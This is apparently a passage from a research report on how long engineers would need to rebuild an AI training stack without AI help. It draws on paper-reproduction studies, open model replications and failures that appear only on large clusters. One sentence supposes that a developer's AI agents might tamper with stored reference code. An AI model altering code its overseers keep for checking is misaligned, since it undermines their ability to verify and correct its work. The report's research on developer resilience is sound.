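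These are calendar days. Raff worked on papers on and off, perhaps sometimes on several at once, so the hours a typical paper took are unknown. But the figures show that a success rate depends heavily on the time allowed. If the 90 papers are typical of his successes, he reproduced only about 32% of all 255 papers within 54 days of starting each one.

He then used a Cox model, a standard method in survival analysis, to estimate how features of a paper affect the time. The model has the form

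λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

where λ(t | x) is roughly the chance of finishing on day t if the work is still unfinished, λ₀(t) is a baseline for that chance, and each x is a feature of the paper. If exp(β) is 2 for some feature, a paper with that feature has twice the chance of being finished on any given day.

The multiplier was 4.46 for papers Raff had to read only once and 0.27 for those he read at least six times, a ratio of about 16. He describes the first figure as a 4.46-fold reduction in reproduction time, which is strictly true only if the baseline chance stays the same from day to day.

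Papers without pseudocode also took less time, and those with terse steps took more. In a more flexible version of the model, longer papers appeared quicker to reproduce, up to about 35 pages, perhaps because they had room for the details. Given two papers, that version correctly predicted which one he would finish first about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The analysis is weakest in how it treats failed attempts. Raff had no record of how long he spent on the 93 papers he never reproduced, so he assumed 218.8 days for each. The results were similar when he assumed 53.5 days instead, which is reassuring.

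### How much the original code helps

Raff found no significant difference between papers with released code and papers without it. But he never read the code, so his result doesn't show how much reading it would have helped him.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) chose the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, then dropped eight that required data or hardware they couldn't get. They spent at most 40 hours of focused work trying to reproduce each of the other 22. They used the original code whenever they could find it and did not contact the papers' authors.

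They reproduced at least part of six of the seven papers that came with code and data (86%), and of five of the 15 that came with data only (33%). With so few papers, a gap this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time even if code made no difference. But code very likely does help, because a team without it has to write its own program instead of mostly running someone else's and filling in missing parts. The 33% rate is therefore the better comparison for a rebuild test.

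Even 33% may be too high, because Gundersen and colleagues finished every experiment for only three of the 22 papers. For another 12, they recorded the full 40 hours without finishing, although they had stopped early on some of these because they could not get a result in the time left. Their totals also seem to ignore unfinished experiments. One paper apparently counts as a full success although they completed only one of its ten experiments.

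The team encountered 20 kinds of problem. The most common, in 12 of the 22 papers, was an ambiguous description of how the authors had implemented a method or experiment. But problems with data were most closely tied to failure. The team reproduced none of the five papers whose dataset differed from the version online, and none of the four that did not explain how the authors had split their data for training and testing. A specification for a data pipeline should therefore include the exact version of every dataset and instructions for splitting it.

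Gundersen and colleagues conclude that good documentation matters more for data than for code, but their evidence about code is very thin because they recorded poor code documentation in only one paper. They also found no link between missing settings and failure to reproduce results, which seems to contradict Raff's earlier study. Raff's result deserves more weight because he found missing settings in 55 papers, while they found them in six.

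His overall success rate was also nearly twice the rate that Gundersen and colleagues had for papers without code, even though his standard was stricter in one respect. He had to reproduce 75% of a paper's claims, while they counted a paper if a single experiment agreed. He had no deadline, and he chose papers that interested him, including well-known methods that he could look up in lecture notes. Gundersen and colleagues covered a wider range of topics with less specialised knowledge. A developer could get a similar gap in results for the same component by changing the time limit or the team.

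### Forty-eight hours against a hidden rubric

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and AI agents could reproduce papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The benchmark contains 20 papers, each with a rubric that one of the paper's authors helped write and that participants never see.

The rubric is a tree. At the top is the whole paper, which branches into its main contributions and then into ever smaller requirements. The smallest are specific enough for an expert to check in less than 15 minutes, and there are 8,316 of them across the 20 papers. Each of these earns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The score for any larger branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it,

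S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is the score of each part and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a team meets two of three equally weighted requirements for implementing a method and none for matching the results. If the method has a weight of 3 and the results have a weight of 1, the team scores 50%.

Some requirements cover whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether its output agrees with the paper. The organisers run each submission on a fresh machine before grading it, so they can tell real output from answers that someone typed into the program.

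For the human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. They collected three attempts to reproduce each of four papers, and matched people with papers they felt confident about. Participants received the paper, clarifications from its authors and, in most cases, the same type of graphics chip as the AI agents. They could search the web but could not see the authors' code. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks, and after the first week only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued.

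The average score was 41.4% on the three papers where the best attempt reached 48 hours. These attempts scored 72.4% on writing correct code, 20.4% on running it and 8.9% on matching the papers' results. A rebuilt component could similarly look nearly finished to a reviewer but fail almost every test of what it does.

The 41.4% is a poor guide to what a typical expert could do without AI help. It comes from the best attempts, and if people's scores on a paper have a standard deviation of ten points, the best of three will be about 8.5 points above the average. The 48 hours also include time when experiments ran unattended, for example overnight, so people worked for less than that. Participants were free to use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the result is a baseline for people with the AI tools of the time. Starace and colleagues had no comparison group without AI.

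People's scores rose slowly in the first few hours, perhaps because they were still reading the paper. OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 26.6% on the three papers, led early but barely improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours. Starace and colleagues say that RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of seven research-engineering tasks from METR, showed a similar pattern, with people overtaking AI agents when both had longer to work. RE-Bench's tasks are more self-contained, and most come with a program that shows participants how well they are doing. A team in a rebuild test would not have such a program, because the acceptance tests are hidden.

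The AI scores are now out of date. In the main 2025 test on all 20 papers, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that a newer system, AiScientist, scored 56.6% and 61.1% in two configurations on a paper where o1 had averaged 38.3%. This comparison covers only one paper, and the two studies may have graded it differently. Still, people might not overtake today's agents after 24 hours. If people took the same test now with AI assistants, their scores might mostly reflect how good the assistants were.

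Chan and colleagues propose a better experiment, which would compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI agents on the same tasks. They consider existing benchmarks such as PaperBench suitable. The group working alone would provide the baseline that a rebuild test needs, but Chan and colleagues warn that differences in people's skills make results from different years hard to compare.

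The older studies are better evidence about unassisted work. Raff finished his attempts in 2017, and the project files that Gundersen and colleagues released are labelled 2018, years before AI coding assistants were common. But programmers then wrote all their code by hand, so engineers who now delegate most of it to AI could be slower without it, even with better libraries.

### What carries over to a rebuild test

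Rebuilding times are likely to vary a great deal between components. Raff's mean reproduction time was four times his median, even though the same person did all the work. It is less clear how much people differ on the same task. PaperBench had three people attempt each paper, but the human score it reports is for the best attempt.

The studies also suggest that a developer should preserve some original code as well as a description. An old version or a slow reference program can answer questions that a written specification leaves open. If the developer fears tampering, it should store these copies where its agents can't change them. Organisers who let a team see the code during the test should say so when they report the time, because that team has an easier task than a team working only from a written description.

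None of these studies measured what share of their time people spent working out unstated details. Ambiguous descriptions were common, and asking authors questions seemed to help, so the share could be large. A rebuild test could measure it if engineers recorded each time they had to guess what the specification meant and how long they took to resolve each uncertainty.

Papers are probably easier to reproduce than a frontier developer's software, partly because they are smaller. Raff put any program of more than 1,500 lines in his most difficult group, and Starace and colleagues excluded papers that needed training across several machines or gave too little detail to reproduce. Authors also write papers for strangers, and other people may have publicly explained or implemented the same method, whereas an internal checkpointing service may have only an outdated design document and a few comments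 in the code.

A developer's own engineers would also have some advantages. They may already know the systems around the missing component, and they have the right data and chips. They only need to make the component work, while someone reproducing a paper also has to repeat its experiments. It is unclear whether these advantages would outweigh the software's greater size and poorer documentation, so organisers can't use the times from these studies to predict how long a particular rebuild will take.

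Test designers can use these reproduction times to avoid setting the time limit too low. Forty hours was rarely enough to finish every experiment in a paper, and after 48 hours even the best attempts in PaperBench had matched few results. One working week might be enough to rebuild a single function, but a team rebuilding a whole component will probably need several weeks.

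## What do open replications and company rebuilds show about whole stacks?

A few groups have put together a complete training stack and published some account of how they did it. Their work resembles a rebuilding test because they usually knew what the finished system had to do and had to build it without the code of the model they were copying. Social scientists call such cases natural experiments, which are useful when nobody has run a real experiment. But it is often hard to tell whether a team succeeded because of its skill or because of what it started with.

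### Copying GPT-3

Meta trained OPT-175B in the winter of 2021–22 to match GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper but offered only as a paid service. The project is probably the best evidence of what people can do at that scale with almost no AI help. At the time, GitHub Copilot was in preview and suggested code as people typed, and agents that could take on a whole programming task did not exist.

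The team could still borrow a lot. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that they took the model sizes and most of the training settings from the GPT-3 paper, the tokenizer from GPT-2, and the text from existing collections. They combined Meta's public library with Megatron-LM to spread the model across 992 chips. They had to make these parts work together, clean the data and keep the run going. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* say the team had 1,024 chips for three months, which left no time to try many settings.

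Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and Zhang and colleagues estimate more than 70 automatic ones. *OPT 175B*, a page of notes on the run, estimates that the chips were training only 52% to 59% of the time. This estimate assumes they always ran at the highest speed the team reported, so the true share was probably higher. Engineers also had to step in when the training error shot up, usually by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the weights.

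Meta's OPT-175B did about as well as GPT-3 on ten of 16 language tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples, and worse on three. Both models performed erratically on the other three. OPT met Meta's goal to "roughly match" GPT-3, but it would have failed a rule that allowed no task to get worse. Differences in testing may explain part of the gap. On MultiRC, one of the tasks where OPT did worse, Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce GPT-3's published score even when they sent the questions to GPT-3 itself. Organisers of a rebuild test can avoid this problem by running the original and the rebuild through the same tests, if they still have the original.

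Nineteen people signed the paper, but they thank others for help with infrastructure, and it is unclear how much of their time the project took. They released their code and a 114-page logbook in which on-call engineers recorded what happened and why they made each change. Zhang and colleagues call the code "the final source of truth" for many details, because papers leave out what researchers consider standard practice or forget to mention. This is another reason for developers to keep old code as well as design documents.

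BigScience, an open collaboration of hundreds of researchers, built a model of almost the same size on a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that training took about three and a half months and that one or two chips failed in a typical week. The researchers chose some settings through their own experiments and took others from published work, including the GPT-3 paper. During the run, new outside research suggested that large models needed more text than people had thought, so they trained BLOOM on another 25 billion tokens.

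### Open projects since 2024

Later teams started with much better public software, some of it from companies that had already trained large models. *OLMo* (2024), the first paper on the Allen Institute's models, thanks the company MosaicML for building the code base that OLMo's developers started from. By the time the institute trained Olmo 3 in 2025, its engineers had their own code and nearly two more years of practice, but they still had trouble with hardware. Ettinger and colleagues report that the final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to stability problems.

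Marin, a project led from Stanford University, wrote more of its own stack. Google's *Stanford's Marin foundation model* says the researchers built a training framework, Levanter, on top of JAX, Google's public library for numerical computing. Their first model, with 8 billion weights, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1. For a 32-billion-weight model, they reused the smaller model's data mix and a design similar to Llama 3's. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says the team trained this model while working mostly on other Marin projects, and attributes this partly to the stability of Google's TPU chips. Google rents out those chips, so it has a financial interest in presenting them as stable.

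Marin works in public, so outsiders could comment while the model was still training. When the model's error began to jump, some told the team the effort was doomed, and others thought the jumps looked acceptable. A team in a closed rebuild test wouldn't get this advice, good or bad.

In 2026 Marin trained a larger mixture-of-experts model and publicly predicted its final loss beforehand. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the prediction as 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower. This is the closest any of these projects came to a fidelity criterion. Organisers could ask a team that has rebuilt a whole stack to make the same kind of prediction, since a team that can forecast a run's loss probably has good control over its software. However, an accurate forecast wouldn't show that the new stack matches the old one unless the old one had produced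 a similar forecast.

Even experienced teams can start a long run without noticing a serious bug. *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, in 2025. About a trillion tokens into the run, the team noticed that the model was doing worse than it should. The cause was a bug in how the code set random numbers on chips that split a layer between them, and the team restarted the run from the beginning.

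Hugging Face also began Open-R1 in January 2025, to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had released the model's weights and a paper about it, but not the training code or data. The Open-R1 team planned first to train small models on R1's answers, then to reproduce the reinforcement learning that had trained R1 to reason, and finally to run the whole process from an untuned model to a finished one. By May 2025 it had finished the first stage, producing a model with 7 billion weights that reasoned about as well as a similar one from DeepSeek. That stage was the easiest, because the team could use R1 to generate as many worked solutions as it needed.

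Successes at larger scale have continued in 2026. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the company Arcee trained on 17 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its error. Arcee took its optimiser from other researchers and developed its own method for sharing work among the model's sub-networks.

### A whole stack in 8,000 lines

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released nanochat, which covers everything from training the tokenizer to a web page where people can chat with the model. It has around 8,000 lines of code (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*). Training a simple chatbot with it takes four hours on a rented machine with eight H100 chips and costs about $100.

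Karpathy wrote nearly all of nanochat by hand, with an AI tool that completed lines as he typed. He tried coding agents a few times but found them "net unhelpful", as Slashdot's *OpenAI Cofounder Builds New Open Source LLM 'Nanochat'* reports. So one very experienced person can write a small but complete stack with only slight AI help, at least if PyTorch handles the arithmetic and the communication between chips. His opinion of the agents is a year old and is about much weaker models than today's.

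The $100 covers the chips but not Karpathy's time. Nanochat also didn't have to keep running for weeks despite broken machines or serve many users at once. An engineer who could write it might still not be able to rebuild a frontier developer's checkpointing service, but someone who couldn't write anything like it would probably struggle with most of the stack. A nanochat-sized exercise is therefore a cheap way to check basic skills before a larger test.

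### Training time is not rebuilding time

The table shows how long the final training runs took. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were in use, including time lost to failures.

| Model | Chips | Training time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 56 days | 1.3 million |
| BLOOM | 384 A100s | About 3.5 months | About 1 million |
| SmolLM3 | 384 H100s | 24 days | 220,000 |
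| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 1,024 H100s | 56 days | 1.4 million |
| nanochat, cheapest version | 8 H100s | 4 hours | 32 |

The largest run used about 43,000 times as many chip-hours as the smallest, mostly because of the size of the models and datasets. (The Olmo 3 figure also includes later training and evaluation.) Once the software works, a run takes weeks because it requires so much arithmetic. A rebuild test would measure how long people take to get the software working, and most of that work happens before a run starts. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of multilingual models, reports that the developers had almost no software trouble during training because they had fixed the bugs in earlier tests. Its figure of 49 days for the 7-billion-weight model excludes that earlier work.

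A project also needs more computing power than its final run uses. Zhang and colleagues put the total for OPT at roughly twice that of the final run once they included trial runs, smaller models and downtime. In a post about OPT, Meta says that the research before a final run can sometimes use ten times as much computing power as the run itself. A rebuilding team could skip much of that research if it had the original settings, but would have to repeat some of it if the settings were lost too.

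Accounts that start with an empty cluster are more useful for comparison with a rebuild test. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes how a small team at the AI company set up its own machines and trained a 70-billion-parameter model "in the span of a few months". Imbue had help from NVIDIA, Dell and the cluster's operator. A large developer could probably get the same help in an emergency.

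Keeping a cluster running can take a lot of staff time even when the software is sound. The team behind K2, a model with 65 billion weights, had hardware trouble almost every week on 480 chips, and one broken chip stopped the whole job. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the engineers kept four spare machines ready, swapped one in after each failure and restarted from the latest checkpoint. Salamandra's developers had to submit a new job by hand whenever an error stopped the run. Organisers who want to measure how long it takes to write software should record this work separately.

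### Leaving Google's tools behind

Yi Tay trained language models at Google before he co-founded Reka, a startup that builds them. *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* (Tay, 2024) describes how he did this work at Reka with the knowledge he already had but without Google's software. A rebuild test would simulate a similar situation, though Tay also had to change chips, programming library and suppliers.

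At Google he could reach his data and programs from anywhere, but Reka rented several clusters with hundreds to thousands of chips each and had to set up each one separately. Some clusters failed every few hours. Others had such slow storage that the software timed out before it finished saving a checkpoint, and some suppliers accidentally deleted checkpoints. Even clusters from the same supplier could differ greatly, and Reka couldn't tell beforehand how good one would be. The records of OPT and BLOOM also suggest that hardware quality varies a lot. OPT's team used 2.6 times as many chips as BLOOM's, but restarted about 12 times a week, while BLOOM had one or two chip failures a week.

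Reka's engineers wrote tools for monitoring and checkpointing, and installed their own file system. Tay would have liked to use the training code he knew from Google, but it had little support outside the company and his colleagues from elsewhere didn't know it, so they chose PyTorch. He spent his first few months struggling with everyday programming tools such as git. He also had to write a converter to change how a model was divided among chips, which Google's software had always done for him.

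By Tay's account, Reka nevertheless took less than a year to produce models that matched GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro. It could run only a few small trials, so the researchers often changed several settings at once and relied on instinct. Tay thinks one of the main reasons this worked was that they already knew from experience which settings were likely to be good.

Tay's experience suggests that knowing how to train a model and knowing how to run the systems underneath are separate skills. A researcher who has always used a company's internal tools may know a lot about training but little about those systems, as Tay did at the start. A developer's own engineers would find a rebuild test easier, because they would keep familiar chips and most of the surrounding software. But if they also lost their scheduler and storage tools, they too might spend months learning the replacements.

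### What "from scratch" left in place

In OpenAI's April 2025 video *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, chief executive Sam Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, guessed five to ten people. The original had taken hundreds. Paino said a much smaller group had already trained GPT-4o, a model of similar ability to GPT-4, using methods developed for GPT-4.5.

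The five to ten people would have had OpenAI's current training stack to work with. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the video, quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on the exact stack it used for GPT-4. The new model needed more chips than one cluster had, so engineers had to make several clusters work on the same run. Retraining the smaller GPT-4 on software that can handle GPT-4.5 is much easier than writing that software. Paino's estimate assumes the stack already exists, so it is almost no guide to how many people it would take to replace it.

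Meta made a broader claim about Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls the model the first product of "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts". Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, wrote in a post quoted by The Next Web (2026) that Meta had "rebuilt our AI stack from scratch" with new infrastructure, architecture and data pipelines. The work took nine months.

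In a technical passage of its announcement, quoted in Feedbagel's *Muse Spark AI Model Development for Personal Superintelligence Scaling*, Meta makes the narrower claim that it "rebuilt our pretraining stack" and improved the model's architecture, optimisation and data selection. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, so this claim doesn't cover reinforcement learning or serving. Meta presumably also kept its data centres, PyTorch (which it created) and many of its thousands of kernels. Its engineers still had the code for their earlier Llama models and could look up how it had dealt with a problem.

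Meta also hired people for the job. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, the data company Wang ran, and that he and Mark Zuckerberg then rebuilt the AI team. A developer in an emergency would mostly have to rely on its existing staff.

Outsiders can't easily judge how good the new stack is. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta says it can match the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier model, with less than a tenth of the computing power. But *Life After Llama* points out that Meta hasn't disclosed Muse Spark's size, architecture, training data or methods. Muse Spark ranked fourth on one independent index of AI ability when it came out, so the stack evidently works, but the ranking doesn't show how much of the stack was new or how much of the improvement came from better data.

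### Which advantages would a rebuilding team share?

Some of the help these teams had would also be available in a rebuild test, so it doesn't make the cases less relevant. For instance, Meta knew that a model like GPT-3 could work before it started OPT. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI said in the GPT-4.5 video that just knowing someone else has done something makes it far easier. People who rebuild a lost component also know that it can work, since the original used to run.

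Published recipes are a more doubtful advantage. OPT's team could copy the settings for GPT-3, and Marin could copy the general design of Llama 3. A frontier developer's staff can also use public recipes, but these may be well behind the company's private methods. If the company has lost the settings for its latest model, copying a public recipe might produce a model that works but is noticeably worse.

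Shared libraries matter at least as much. Salamandra's developers used NVIDIA's NeMo framework, and every team in the table used PyTorch. These cases are good evidence that people can assemble a stack from public parts, but weak evidence about whether people could write the parts or match a company's private kernels and communication software. They give organisers some idea of what to expect if a team may use public substitutes, but there are hardly any precedents for a test that forbids them.

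Distillation, training one model on another's output, can produce good results without reproducing the process that made the first model good. Open-R1's first stage did this deliberately. SmolLM3 was trained partly on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, and other models generated much of Olmo 3's midtraining data. A developer that loses its training code may still have its finished models and could distil from them. But a distilled model's score is not evidence that a team has rebuilt the original's reinforcement learning.

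A rebuild test would remove AI coding help, but it is hard to estimate from these cases how much that help contributes. OPT and BLOOM came too early for it to matter much. Karpathy describes what he used, but most of the newer projects have no comparable record. By the time Meta rebuilt its stack, many programmers were using agents every day. Later projects also had better chips, better libraries and more published advice, so if they needed fewer people or less time than OPT, nobody could say how much of the saving came from AI.

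### Why there is no pass rate

All the projects described here produced a working model, but most attempts may still fail. A company that spends a year on a training stack and gives up has little reason to announce it. Suppose 30 teams try and ten succeed. If nine of the successful teams publish an account but only one of the unsuccessful teams does, nine of the ten published accounts will describe a success, even though only a third of the teams succeeded.

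Raff could calculate a success rate for his attempts to reproduce papers because he counted the 93 that failed. Nobody has kept a similar record for whole stacks. It isn't always clear what should count as a failure, because some projects stop after finishing part of what they planned and others may have no deadline. OPT could count as a success or a failure, depending on how closely it had to match GPT-3. Even a complete record would mix projects as different as a one-person chatbot and a company's whole training system, so the overall success rate would not predict the result of any particular test.

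These cases show that some teams can rebuild a whole stack. Imbue took a few months, Meta took nine, and Reka took less than a year, all with experienced people and a lot of existing software. A developer could reasonably plan for a rebuild to take months, because finishing in weeks would be faster than any of these three. These cases don't establish an upper limit, because the slowest teams are the least likely to have published.

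Developers could avoid the same gap in the record of rebuild tests by registering each test with an outside body before it starts, listing the component, the time limit and the fidelity criterion. Marin does something similar by opening a public page for an experiment before running it. A frontier developer would not want to publish its plans, but an evaluator that already has access to its code could keep the list of registered tests and later report how many the company started, finished and passed.

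## Which failures appear only at frontier scale?

A developer can rarely spare its largest cluster for an exercise, so it will probably test a rebuilt training component on a few dozen chips. A component that works there may still fail on tens of thousands. Engineers can easily simulate some of these failures on a small cluster once they know about them, but others depend on the size of the cluster.

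### How often chips fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model. The job used 16,384 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). All the chips work in step, so one failure can stop the whole job. Meta blamed confirmed or suspected hardware faults for about 78% of the interruptions. The failure rate comes to one for every

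16,384 × 54 × 24 ÷ 419 ≈ 50,700 chip-hours.

At that rate, 64 chips would run for an average of 33 days between failures, and 100,000 chips for 30 minutes. A two-week test on 64 chips would have a 65% chance of no failures, so the team's recovery code might never run. Short jobs may be even less likely to have a chip fail. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found no chip failures among the evaluation jobs on one cluster, perhaps because they were brief and put less stress on the hardware.

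The rate per chip varies a lot, though, even within Meta.

| Meta job | Chips | Average time between failures | Chip-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 50,700 |
| A later recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,500 |
| Largest jobs | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

The figure for smaller jobs comes from *TrainMover* (2024). The last two rows draw on *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The third row assumes eight chips per server. At its rate, 100,000 chips would have a failure every 50 minutes, not every 18. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another, so it is unclear how much of that figure they measured.

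New hardware may explain some of the variation. OpenAI staff say failure rates are high early in the life of a new generation of chips and drop later, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, automatically generated notes on OpenAI's video about that model. Newer chips can also be less reliable in some respects. A production study cited in *Leto* (2026) found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip on NVIDIA's H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more memory. A developer should therefore estimate its failure rate from its own recent records rather than from Llama 3's.

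### Recovery that works on 64 chips

A frontier training run has to recover from failures hundreds of times, mostly without engineers' help. In 54 days of Llama 3's training, engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. A rebuilt checkpointing service that restored the wrong data once in every 100 attempts would have spoiled about four of Llama 3's recoveries. But a month-long test on 64 chips would probably include only one recovery, which would probably work.

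Recovery also gets slower as clusters grow. Meta's communication library took 17 seconds to connect 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds to connect 98,000, roughly twice what a proportional increase would predict. Full recovery, including everything else that has to restart, took up to ten minutes. If a failure comes every 18 minutes, the cluster trains for only eight of them, or 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues raised the share of time spent training to 80% by dividing the chips into groups that hold copies of the model, so that the other groups can continue training while one recovers. A team could therefore rebuild the older, simpler recovery method correctly, pass a test on 64 chips and still waste more than half of a frontier cluster's time.

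On a cluster that large, a second failure will often occur before the job has recovered from the first. If chips fail just as often during recovery, a second failure would interrupt 43% of ten-minute recoveries. On 64 chips, at Llama 3's failure rate, a second failure would interrupt about 0.02% of them.

Restarting the software doesn't always fix a failure. *Leto* cites a study of a 256-chip cluster in which a restart on the same hardware fixed 73% of failures, but across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting fixed only 22.7%. A team that tests its service only by restarting healthy machines would skip the harder work of finding and replacing a faulty one.

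Some faults produce no error message. For example, a chip that slows down can delay thousands of others, because they wait for it at every step. Suppose each chip has a one in 10,000 chance of being slow on any given step. This would delay 0.6% of steps on 64 chips and 81% on 16,384.

Engineers also interrupt large jobs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) counts 9,582 manual interruptions in three months across all of ByteDance's language model training, mostly to speed up the code or try new settings. A rebuilt stack has to support changes to its software in the middle of a run.

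Distance and electricity cause problems that a small cluster doesn't have. At Meta, messages between chips in different buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack, and a 64-chip test might use only a few racks. When tens of thousands of chips pause together, for example to wait for a checkpoint, a data centre's power use can change instantly by tens of megawatts. A rebuilt checkpointing service that makes chips wait more often could strain the power supply, and no 64-chip test would show the problem.

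### Bugs that need an unusual moment

While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers had several unexplained problems with apparently different symptoms. They voted on the likely cause, and the correct answer, a bug in PyTorch's summation function torch.sum, got the fewest votes. OpenAI mostly used its own kernels and called PyTorch's only for a few operations that had little effect on speed. One of those calls ran code in torch.sum that most users never reach. When an engineer fixed the faulty line, all the symptoms disappeared.

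The bug crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps, and *GPT 4.5* quotes one of the engineers describing this as "very easy to dismiss". The crash could be even rarer in a small test. Suppose a bug crashes a run on 100,000 chips once every 1,000 steps, and any chip is equally likely to trigger it. On 64 chips, it would crash the run about once every 1.6 million steps, or about once a year at 20 seconds a step, which is normal for Meta's largest jobs.

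If certain inputs trigger a bug, a test on one chip can expose it in seconds, provided someone thinks to try them. Knowing to try them is very hard until engineers have found the cause. The same applies to public substitutes, which may have bugs that appear only when a developer uses them in an unusual way.

A bug may also depend more on a heavy workload than on a large cluster. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in Rockset, a system that searches data for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Bronson's team first assumed the crashes had a single cause, but realised there were two after ChatGPT wrote a script to sort a year's crash records. One server's processor was calculating wrongly, and a public library called GNU libunwind had a bug more than 18 years old.

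The library helps programs recover from internal errors. Each recovery had a gap of about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds in which an interruption could erase the address of the next instruction. Rockset interrupted itself every 10⁻² seconds of processor time to measure its workload, so the chance of a crash was about 10⁻⁸ per recovery. But an overloaded server could perform 10,000 recoveries a second, and so crash about every 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours.

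By Bronson's estimate, a single server as busy as the real ones could therefore have exposed the bug in an afternoon. Hundreds of lightly loaded servers might not have exposed it in weeks. Before paying for more machines, organisers should reproduce the busiest conditions a component has faced. The case also suggests that people rebuilding a system without AI would need to be able to write their own tools for sorting crash records.

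OpenAI's staff said a large run was very unlikely to start without bugs, so it would be unfair to expect a rebuilt stack to have none. A better test might be how quickly the team notices and fixes bugs.

### Unstable training

In the attention step, a model gives each earlier token a score, s, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).

A token that scores 10 points higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight. If the scores keep growing during training, almost all the weight can go to a single token, and the training error may jump.

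Scores can grow in this way with Muon, a newer rule for updating a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2 (unrelated to LLM360's K2) in 2025. It added a safeguard called QK-Clip to keep the scores down, according to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026). *DriveZero* (2026), which applies the method to a driving model, explains that after each update, the software finds the largest score in each attention head, one of several parallel calculations in a layer. If the score is over a limit, the software shrinks the query and key weights, the two sets of weights that produce it. Kimi K2's limit was 100, so if a score reached 400, halving both sets would bring it back to 100.

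A team could leave out QK-Clip, or write it incorrectly, and still pass a small test. In *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers further trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights using Muon. Its largest attention score stayed within 1% of where it started, so the model didn't need the safeguard. That score was about 4,800, or 48 times Kimi K2's limit, but the model worked normally. Organisers should therefore compare how the scores change in the original and the rebuild, rather than fail a rebuild just because its scores are above some fixed number.

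They can also lower the limit so that the safeguard activates. *MUON-RT* set each head's limit 10% above its highest score in the first ten steps, and QK-Clip then activated eight times in one run. This is a useful way to test any safeguard that rarely runs. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run set to skip five updates whenever a batch of data called for an unusually large change to the weights. This happened only twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737, so a 1,000-step test of the same software would never have used that code.

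Some large models train stably. Meta saw few jumps in the error of its largest Llama 3 model and never had to intervene to correct them. But Marin's 32-billion-weight model did have jumps, and Chan and colleagues cite it as an example of how people monitor large runs with rules of thumb and make changes as they go. It is hard to know when to step in. At OpenAI, alarming signs turned out to be harmless about half the time. Even a team that rebuilds the monitoring software perfectly still has to judge which jumps matter.

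### Chips that calculate wrongly

A faulty chip sometimes returns a wrong number without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's 419 interruptions to it. In the later job on about 32,000 chips, 37 interruptions involved corruption or other numerical errors, and engineers traced them to seven servers. Finding each cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

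A small test would probably miss such a server. If seven of about 4,000 servers are faulty, eight servers chosen at random have a 1.4% chance of including one.

Corruption can also do damage without a visible jump in the training error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared training the same model on healthy servers and on servers that a cloud company had withdrawn because they calculated wrongly. The software gave identical results unless the hardware miscalculated. The training error stayed similar, but the weights drifted apart. The miscalculations occurred at irregular times and followed a different pattern on each faulty server.

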